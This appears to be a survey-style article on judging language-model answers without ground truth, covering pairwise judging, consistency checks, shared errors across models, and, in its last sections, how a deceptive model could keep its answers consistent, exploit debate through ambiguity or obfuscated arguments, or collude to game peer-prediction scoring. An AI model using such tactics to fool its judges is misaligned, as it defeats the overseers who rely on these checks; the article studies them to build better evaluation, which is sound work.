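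Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, studied this kind of case using 319 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a test designed to fool judges. In each pair, one answer follows the user's instructions, and the other doesn't but looks better. Five models judged the pairs in two ways, by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two. The last column of the table shows a remedy that Jeong and colleagues propose, in which the judge comments on each answer separately and then uses the comments to choose.

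| Judge | Correct with separate scores | Correct with comparison | Correct with comments, then comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% |

All five judges were less accurate when comparing the answers than when scoring them separately, and the weaker judges mostly lost more accuracy. Seeing the answers together must have made the judges favor the attractive one more strongly. Reducing noise alone should have made them more accurate, since each was right more than half the time with separate scores.

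Jeong and colleagues suggest that a judge comparing two answers relies on whatever most easily distinguishes them, as an interviewer might pick the more fluent candidate over the more skilled one. They had a judge explain its reasoning and read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge chose the bad answer despite correctly describing what was wrong with it.

Separate comments help because they make the judge assess each answer before the other one can distract it. Asking for the same comments while the judge could see both answers helped much less, and left GPT-3.5 Turbo at 38%.

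On MT-Bench, which contains ordinary chatbot answers, comparison was better for four of the five judges, by 5 to 17 percentage points. Jeong and colleagues attribute the reversal to the absence of deliberately misleading answers. Part of it may simply be due to ties, which put separate scoring at a disadvantage on MT-Bench. The separate scores there were whole numbers, which often tie, while on LLMBar they were averages weighted by the judge's probabilities, which rarely do.

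### When the judge can't see the difference

Comparison also fails if the judge cannot tell what makes one answer better. In the opening example, if A and B look equally good to the judge on average, it has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, however much noise the comparison removes.

Judging research ideas may be close to this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. These researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that humans would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

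With 92 pairs, a measured 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%. Even the top of that range is below the estimate for humans.

Baig and colleagues measure agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to useful results. One reader of the *TASTE* forum post objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used little computation and no web search. More effort might change both the researchers' and the model's judgments.

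These experiments suggest that comparison is most promising when a judge can tell good answers from bad but its scores often tie or vary from one occasion to the next. They also suggest that comparison is risky when one answer may have been written to impress, because its polish then affects only one side of the comparison. If the judge can't describe what a better answer would look like, neither comparison nor scoring answers individually is likely to help.

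### Judges who contradict themselves

Comparisons also let someone without any ground truth test the judge, by applying consistency checks to its verdicts. If the answers have a true order of quality, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong in one or two of those verdicts. Similarly, if a judge prefers A when A comes first and B when B comes first, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

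Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used both checks on 13 models. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had the models compare every pair in both orders. They counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict, and the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. If a true ranking exists, the judge made at least as many errors as the second count.

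Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 7% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when all six came from the same model and so were closer in quality. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14% and 44%, respectively. For human judges, they were 15% and 33%, but these include disagreement between people because a different person judged each order.

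Across the 13 models, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates on two labelled benchmarks. As with forecasters, general ability could explain both the inconsistency and the errors. A bad judge can also pass these checks. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle or change its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Even a judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in only a quarter of sets of three answers, on average.

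Order effects are the easiest inconsistency to remove. The judge compares each pair in both orders and averages the results. If it gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the average is 55%. Averaging cancels a preference for the first position, but not a preference for long answers, which is the same in both orders.

Wang and colleagues also averaged over both orders, as one of two ways to remove contradictions among larger sets of answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of sets containing a contradiction fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Most of these contradictions involved ties. For example, a judge might call A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. A careful judge could do this if the differences between A and B and between B and C were too small to notice but the difference between A and C was not. They report that accuracy also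 rose by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points. However, they counted a tie as wrong whenever one answer was better, so breaking ties at random would also have corrected some of those errors.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges were changing their criteria from pair to pair. They had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. The judge then changed its verdict 16% less often when the order of the answers was swapped, and gave 11% fewer verdicts that didn't fit a single ranking. Fixed criteria make a judge more consistent, but if the criteria are wrong, the judge will apply the same mistake to every pair.

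A Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single strength score, θ, so its final ranking has no cycles, and it treats contradictory verdicts as noise. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extended the model, using the contradictions to decide how much to trust each judge. They divided the difference in strength between two answers, θᵢ − θⱼ, by a number estimated separately for each judge. When that number is large, the judge's preferences barely follow the differences in strength, so the judge has less influence on the ranking.

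Qian and colleagues tried this with eight small open models judging summaries of news articles. A judge's estimated reliability correlated at 0.90 with how rarely it produced cycles and at 0.72 with how well it matched human rankings. Averaging the judges' preferences gave a rank correlation of 0.45 with human scores. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model raised this to 0.49, and weighting the judges raised it to 0.51. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting a single ranking, and less from knowing which judges contradicted themselves. They also point out that the method may keep a bias toward longer answers if most of the judges consistently share it, because without ground truth it can't distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

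## Using repeated answers, and the errors that repetition hides

A judge who can't tell which of two answers is better may still be able to tell whether they match. Several methods use such matches to decide how far to trust an answer. Most date from 2023, and later studies have shown which errors they miss.

### Four methods

The simplest method is self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced for language models. The user asks the same question several times, with the model set to vary its output, and takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The idea is that a hard problem often has several routes to the right answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers.

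Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time, and we sample 25 answers and choose the most common one. The right answer will usually win if the mistakes are scattered over many different answers. But if the mistakes are all the same, the wrong answer gets 60% of the samples on average, and the vote is right only about 15% of the time. Voting makes the answer the model gives most often even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct.

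Many systems now also use the share of samples that give the winning answer as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that self-consistency was introduced only to raise accuracy, so this second use needs separate evidence.

Longer texts rarely match as a whole, so SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) checks them sentence by sentence. Suppose a model writes a short biography of a chemist. The user asks for five more versions, and a program checks whether each one supports each sentence of the first. If all five give the same birthplace as the first but four give a different year of death, the year in the first is probably invented.

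Semantic entropy, also from 2023, deals with short answers that differ only in wording. A language model sorts the samples into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If all ten samples fall in one group, the entropy is 0. A split of eight and two gives 0.50, and a split of four, three and three gives 1.09. The higher the entropy, the less the user should trust the answer.

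The newest of the four methods needs only one answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the question and the first model's answer. The second model writes nothing. A program reads off the probability pₜ that it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, and computes its surprise over all T tokens:

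surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 10. If it gives both 0.9, the surprise is 1.1. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3 8B states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen 2.5 7B gives "1942" a low probability, which marks the answer as doubtful.

### Comparing these methods with a direct grade

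Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

Gorbett and Jana tested their method on small open models with at most 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they also had the second model grade the answer directly, by asking it whether the answer was correct. The table gives averages over pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points. The models answered the trivia questions in TriviaQA both with and without a source text.

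| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model grades the answer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Comparing the two models' answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Direct grading was close to guessing on three of the four tests, although the same model's surprise was quite informative. These models evidently had relevant knowledge that a yes/no question didn't bring out. Larger models grade much better than this, so the gap may not stay this large.

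Simply comparing the two models' answers did best on three of the four. But the second model was more accurate in these pairs, so the comparison was partly like grading against a fairly good answer key. Surprise can fail when the second model is no more accurate than the first. In one pair whose TriviaQA accuracy differed by one point, surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing.

Ding tested how well agreement among sampled answers and a model's own grade each predict correctness, using 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. For GPT-4.1-mini, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and the model's own grade had a correlation of 0.19. With so few questions, the model's own grade could easily be the better predictor.

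Which method works better depends heavily on whether the errors repeat. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers from four open models and drew 15 more samples for each question. They counted an error as consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the original answer, and otherwise as inconsistent. They then used trivia and school science questions to test how well each method separated right answers from each kind of error.

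| Method | Errors that vary | Consistently wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Model grades its own answer | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |

Semantic entropy beat the direct grade in all eight comparisons when the errors varied across repeated answers, and lost seven of eight when they didn't. The second result is partly due to the test's design, because semantic entropy measures how much answers vary, and these answers were chosen because they didn't vary. Still, it shows that an inaccurate direct grade can catch errors that comparing repeated answers misses.

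Tan and colleagues also compared models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but consistently wrong answers stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If newer models follow the same pattern, comparing repeated answers will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

### Agents that act in many steps

An AI agent may search, open documents or change a booking before answering. Two runs can reach the same answer by different steps, so a judge can compare the steps as well as the answers.

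*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. When the ten runs contained at most two different sequences of actions, the models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly. When the runs contained four or more, they answered 41% to 65% correctly. Some of this gap arises because hard questions make every model erratic. After Mehta allowed for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained strong for Gemini 3 Pro, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

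Mehta then used groups of three runs in two ways, by taking a vote and by answering only when all three agreed.

| Model | One run | Vote of three | Only when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 65% |

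Voting across runs hardly helped. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps that commit the agent to a wrong path, so its errors tend to repeat. Withholding an answer when the runs disagreed worked much better for three of the four models, but left over a third of the questions unanswered. This method could not catch consistently wrong answers, which made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's.

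On 100 of the questions, Mehta also asked three of the models to rate their own confidence. Consistency between runs detected failures with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the self-ratings.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) found a much smaller difference. They tested five models on four sets of tasks, including airline bookings and telephone support. Comparing the agent's actions with those in three extra runs gave an average AUROC of 0.705. Having the model assess its own work, which takes one extra call, gave 0.691. Both averages use the best variant for each model and task set. The first method had four variants to choose from and the second had only two, so even this small lead may not be real.

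No method worked on every set of tasks. On the airline tasks, self-assessment by Qwen3.5-9B scored below 0.5, while a comparison in which another model judged whether the runs reached the same outcome scored 0.87. On the telecom tasks, the same comparison scored only 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini. The agent succeeded on only 11% of those tasks, so most of the runs that matched were failures.

The result also depends on how closely the judge compares the actions. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the similarity of repeated runs by six models on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice and order of tools scored 0.87, but the details the agents passed to those tools scored only 0.69. A check that compared only tool names would treat a $50 refund and a $500 refund as the same action.

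### How many errors pass a consistency check

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, counted the errors that such a check misses. They took 200 questions from each of four financial question sets: Levels 1 and 2 of the CFA exam for financial analysts, the CMT exam for market technicians, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used other models to write and check variants of the questions.

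There were ten kinds of rewording, with three variants of each. Three kinds changed the answer options, by reordering them, relabelling them or rewording the wrong ones. The other seven changed the question, by paraphrasing it, translating it, adding true context, adding irrelevant text, swapping symmetric conditions, negating it (which changes the correct answer) or varying the instructions on how to reason.

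Zhang and colleagues made 23,170 observations, each combining one question with one kind of rewording. For each observation, they scored how well the four answers agreed, from 0 to 1, and counted a score of 0.8 or more as consistent.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed as consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Flagged as inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
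| All answers | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

An answer that the check flags is almost six times as likely to be wrong as one that passes. The likelihood ratio in favor of the answer being correct is about 1.5 for a pass and about 0.19 for a flag, so a flag is much stronger evidence of a wrong answer than a pass is of a correct one.

Yet 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or 60%, passed. The check still did better than chance, because 90% of all answers passed, and flagging the same number at random would have let through about 90% of the errors. But about 1 in 17 of the answers that passed was wrong.

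Of the errors that passed, 78% were identical in every variant, so a vote among the variants could not have corrected them. The share was 100% for all three kinds of change to the options and 68% for paraphrases. It was zero in the 67 cases with added irrelevant text, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0, errors that passed fell only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations. They take this as evidence that most of these errors are deeply fixed, but much of the flatness comes from the scoring. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, a single dissenting answer lowers the score from 1 to 0.59, with no possible score in between. At a threshold of 0.8, all four answers must already agree, so raising it further can change little.

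The share of errors that passed varied a great deal between the sets:

| Question set | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that passed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

Surprisingly, errors repeated the most on FinQA, where the answers are numbers rather than a choice of options and there are far more ways to be wrong. With so many possible wrong answers, random slips tend to produce different ones, but a model that misunderstands which row of a table the question is about may make the same mistake every time. Some of the repeated errors could also be faults in the answer key, since a model that keeps giving the right answer to a wrongly marked question looks consistently wrong.

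All the observations come from 800 questions, so one repeated mistake can be counted many times. The percentages are therefore less certain than the large number of observations suggests.

On harder questions, agreement among a model's answers can be almost useless to a judge as a sign of correctness. Ding collected 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had drawn from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples for each question. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, which happened in 77% of cases, it was still wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave consistent answers less often, but its consistency was a better sign of correctness, with the error rate falling from 48% to 36% when its samples agreed.

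### Why a second model helps less than expected

The obvious remedy for repeated errors is to ask another model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 14B consistently got wrong. But the test was strict, because Llama had to repeat the mistake in every sample, and Llama was also much larger. Other studies have found far more overlap between models' errors.

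Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items that both had answered. If the models' errors were independent, they would be expected to share about 45. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 items, 3.5 times as many. Counting every item that both got wrong raises the total to 282, over six times the expected number. If the two had similar error rates, then when one was wrong, the other would also have been wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the two gave the same wrong answer, the kind of error that would mislead a judge who checks only whether answers match.

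Four other studies measured shared errors in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models that were both wrong chose the same option, using multiple-choice answers from 349 models on the public HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 on Helm's. Ding made a similar count for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for competition mathematics problems that all 67 models got wrong.

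| Study | Measure | Found | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% if models chose at random |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% if models chose at random |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% from each model's habits in choosing options |
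| Kohli | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 9.1% | 0.02% if judges erred independently |
| Chen | Problems that every model gets wrong | 5.2% (17 of 330) | 2.3% from the correlations between pairs |

Some of this overlap comes from the questions themselves. Hard questions are hard for every model, and one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Many of Kohli's sentences were also deliberately ambiguous, so an "error" may be a reasonable minority view. But Kohli found that human disagreement about each item explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Whatever the cause of the overlap, a judge who sees only that the answers agree will be just as badly misled.

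Kohli also calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and a hundred with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.5. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and better on two others.

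Chen's result shows that even these correlations can understate the risk of shared errors. They describe pairs of models, but when every model in a larger group is wrong, no way of voting or choosing among their answers can help. That happened more than twice as often as would be expected from the pairwise correlations.

Forecasting errors can be highly correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a surprising outcome shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction. If half of the events happened and two forecasters independently picked random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have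 a correlation of 0.86. The reported figures are therefore weak evidence that the models' forecasts are related.

### Making errors differ

The usual advice is to choose models from different companies, which helps a little. Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. But accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors were all made up of models from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes to 1.9.

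Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why reducing the correlation may achieve little. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each of two models accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering one model's error rate from 20% to 15% has almost the same effect. A judge who picks a second model that is less accurate but whose errors are less correlated with the first's may therefore gain nothing.

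They tested this on 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. In one version, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly.

Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated samples from one model when the models were equally good. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models of similar size. The mixed samples were better at identifying wrong answers. The other models' disagreement was most informative on questions where the first model always gave the same answer, so that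 its repeated samples gave no sign of an error.

Changing the prompt has had mixed results. Rewording the instructions to Kohli's panel, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the panel worth about 2.2 votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. Changes aimed at a known weakness can be more useful. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer across orders on only 35% of them. Repeating the questions with the options in their original order would have hidden this dependence on position.

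Consistency checks on an agent work better if each run starts from the beginning. An agent that continues from the same record carries forward any mistake already in it. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the record of an airline task fixed and resampled only the next action, they got an AUROC of at most 0.59, a weaker signal than from repeating whole tasks.

Asking the opposite question can expose some errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that when both models accepted the false claim, both also accepted the true one in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset, and so contradicted themselves. In the remaining cases, at least one model rejected the true claim, so its two answers were consistent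 and did not reveal the error.

In principle, the best second answer would come from a different method or different evidence. If two models read the same faulty transcript of a contract, they will probably report the same wrong date, even if their training differed. A model that works from the payment records instead would not be exposed to the transcript's error. Someone who doubts a total can have it recomputed from the individual invoices rather than asking for the same calculation again. None of these studies tests this approach directly, so they don't show how much it would help.

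## Checking answers from a model that may be trying to mislead

A model that is trying to mislead the judge about the date of a contract, unlike one that makes an honest mistake, has a reason to make its other answers fit the wrong date. It can work out which other facts depend on the date and change those too. In the notation used earlier, this raises s, the chance that a wrong answer passes the check, towards a, the chance that a right one does. Once s equals a, passing the check is no evidence that an answer is right.

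Psychologists have studied the same problem in police suspects, who often have time to agree on a story before anyone questions them.

### Suspects who have rehearsed

*Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviewed 20 studies and concluded that groups of liars are often as consistent as groups telling the truth, and sometimes more so. Liars who have prepared repeat what they agreed to say, while people telling the truth have to reconstruct the event from memory, adding, losing and changing details each time. Liars also keep their stories simple and vague, so there are fewer details for them to disagree on. Police officers and the public both tend to treat inconsistency as a sign of lying, but when observers in one study used consistency to judge whether adults were lying, they were right only 52.5% to 70% of the time.

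But liars can rehearse only for the questions they expect. *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2009) tested whether unexpected questions would catch liars more reliably. Some pairs of people had lunch together in a restaurant, and other pairs only pretended they had. All of them had a chance to prepare. An interviewer then saw each person separately and began with questions they were likely to expect, such as what they had done in the restaurant. The interviewer next asked about space and time, such as where the closest diners were sitting and who finished eating first, and finally had each person sketch the layout of the restaurant.

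Comparing the two partners' answers to the expected questions separated liars from truth-tellers no better than chance. Comparing their answers about space, or their drawings, worked much better. The law firm Bennett and Bennett (2009) gave the rates in a blog post about the study:

| What the partners' answers were about | Truth-tellers correctly classified | Liars correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
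| Positions in the restaurant | 60% | 80% |
| Drawing of the layout | 80% | 75% |

Matching drawings therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.25 = 3.2 in favor of the truth, and clashing drawings have one of 0.20/0.75 = 0.27. The drawings are useful evidence, but not enough to convict anyone. A reader of the blog post pointed out that if only 10% of people lie to the police, 82% of those whose answers about positions clash will be telling the truth. The same calculation for the drawings gives 71%.

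Vernham and colleagues report that later studies found the same pattern in other adults, in children and in people lying about their plans. In one exception, truth-tellers were more consistent on the expected questions as well.

Unexpected questions seem to help much less when an interviewer has to decide on the spot. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, had 60 students fetch boxes from a room across their campus and another 60 pretend to have done so. Ten trained interviewers questioned them one at a time and decided after each interview whether the student was lying. They were right 48% of the time with expected questions, 50% with unexpected questions about planning and 65% with unexpected questions about space and time. With 40 interviews per question type, even the 65% could be due to chance. People who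 later read the transcripts did better when the questions were unexpected.

This experiment had no pairs, so the interviewers had no second account to compare with the first. Parkhouse and Ormerod also cite a reanalysis of earlier research on this style of interviewing, in which statistical comparisons of the answers were right 78% of the time and human judges were right 62% of the time. Both points suggest that the benefit comes more from comparing two records than from the impression an answer makes. A judge of AI systems is well placed to compare records, because every answer leaves a transcript.

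Interviewers can also compare a suspect's story with evidence that the suspect doesn't know they have. Another paper called *Outsmarting the Liars*, a review by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, gives the example of camera footage showing the suspect's car. The interviewer asks what the suspect did last Sunday afternoon, then whether anyone drove the car, and only afterwards mentions the footage. An innocent driver will usually say they drove it, while a guilty one is likely to deny it, which contradicts the footage. In a 2006 experiment, interviewers trained in this technique were right 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for untrained interviewers. Someone checking an AI agent may have similar evidence, such as a log of the files it opened, and can notice that the agent's account doesn't fit the log without being an expert in its task.

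### Questioning copies of a model

Unlike a police officer questioning a suspect, a judge questioning an AI system can copy the model, question each copy and restart from any point in the conversation. The copies can't communicate unless someone gives them a way to.

But the restaurant experiment doesn't carry over directly to copies of a model. Two people who have to invent the position of a table will often choose different places, while two copies of one model may choose the same place because they produce their answers in the same way. The juries described earlier, each made up of one model, voted almost identically, which suggests that copies would often invent the same answer. An unexpected question is therefore more likely to expose two different models than two copies of the same one.

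Copies are more useful when they know different things. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Writeup*, while working on debate at OpenAI. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The team found that a dishonest debater could exploit ambiguous words. Suppose it claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It splits the claim into three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first half, and 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. Each defence sounds reasonable, but together they count 5 twice.

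The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent can question an earlier version of the debater and quote the reply. The earlier version has no information about which half of the claim the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the meaning of "between" to suit that half. If it says that 5 belongs to the first range only, the second half of the claim fails.

Checking for consistency works when the debater has to contradict itself to defend a false claim. It doesn't work against what Barnes called an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the flaw. A debater that can't find the flaw in its argument can give the same answers about every step, and so can its copies.

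*LM vs LM* (2023), by Cohen and colleagues, used cross-examination to find factual errors. One language model made a claim, and a second questioned it over several turns, looking for answers inconsistent with the claim. The method detected errors substantially better than the alternatives the team tried. However, the examined model was mistaken rather than deceptive. A deceptive model that can see the whole conversation can make each new answer fit the earlier ones. Even the forecasting model that Andrews and Sarkar tested, which wasn't trying to deceive, did this when it saw all the questions at once. An examiner who suspects deception should therefore ask important questions in separate sessions.

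### Peer prediction

Unlike cross-examination, which needs someone to think of the right question, peer prediction needs only several respondents' answers to the same question. Economists developed it to pay people for honest reports that nobody could check, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

The method scores one respondent, the source, by how much its answer helps an observer predict the answer of another respondent, the target. The observer is a language model, and may be much weaker than the respondents. It first estimates the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's answer, then does so again after seeing it. The source's score is

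log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the observer's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the source scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 points. If it lowers the probability to 0.4, the source loses ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 points. An answer that leaves the prediction unchanged scores zero. Every respondent takes a turn as source and as target, and a respondent's total is the sum of its scores as a source.

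The observer reads three earlier questions with the answers that "Alice" (the source) and "Bob" (the target) gave to each, followed by the new question and Alice's answer. The program then makes the observer reproduce Bob's actual answer word for word and records the probability it gave to those words. For the comparison, the observer sees Bob's earlier answers but none of Alice's, so Alice gets no credit for what the observer can predict from Bob's usual writing. The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the score depends mostly on the reasoning and only slightly on the final answer.

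A small example shows why a respondent who lies alone tends to lose points. Two respondents answer a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely to be right. Each privately gets it right 80% of the time, independently of the other, so their private answers match 68% of the time. The observer knows this, so after hearing one respondent's answer, it raises its probability that the other will give the same answer from 0.5 to 0.68.

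| What the respondents do | Source's average score |
|---|---|
| Both report their private answer | 0.07 |
| The source always says yes, and the target is honest | −0.07 |
| The source reverses its answer, and the target is honest | −0.21 |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.07 |

The first three rows show what a judge would hope for. In the last row, both respondents always lie and score as well as if they had told the truth, because two reversed answers match as often as two honest ones. The score measures how informative one answer is about another, and answers are just as informative about each other when everyone lies in the same way.

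### What the honesty theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, no respondent can expect to raise its score by lying. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any respondent a higher expected score, though others can give the same score, as the last row of the table shows.

"Honest" here means reporting one's private answer, even if it is wrong, so a model that repeats a misconception it believes is being honest. If most of the respondents share the misconception, their answers will help predict one another and they will score well. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed respondent can still earn a high score, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But the observer has to infer this from the answer it reads, and a very weak observer may not be able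 to.

The theorem also assumes that the respondents try to maximise their score, so it does not cover a model that would accept a low score to mislead the judge about one important question.

It assumes, too, that all respondents and observers have the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are likely to be related. Qiu and colleagues call this unrealistic and prove a second theorem without it. If each participant's beliefs come independently from the same population, and the beliefs don't differ too wildly, honesty is approximately an equilibrium once the numbers of respondents and observers are both at least

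(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

I₀ limits how strongly one respondent's answer can bear on another's, and L₀ limits how far beliefs can differ. |A| is the number of possible answers, ε is the most that anyone could gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, beliefs can differ by a factor of about 2.7. With these values, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 respondents and as many observers. Part of the proof refers to a version with ε squared, which would require many more. The experiments used a handful of respondents and often a single observer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results.

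### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions from existing tests in mathematics, science, law, medicine and other fields. They removed the multiple-choice options and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy at the end.

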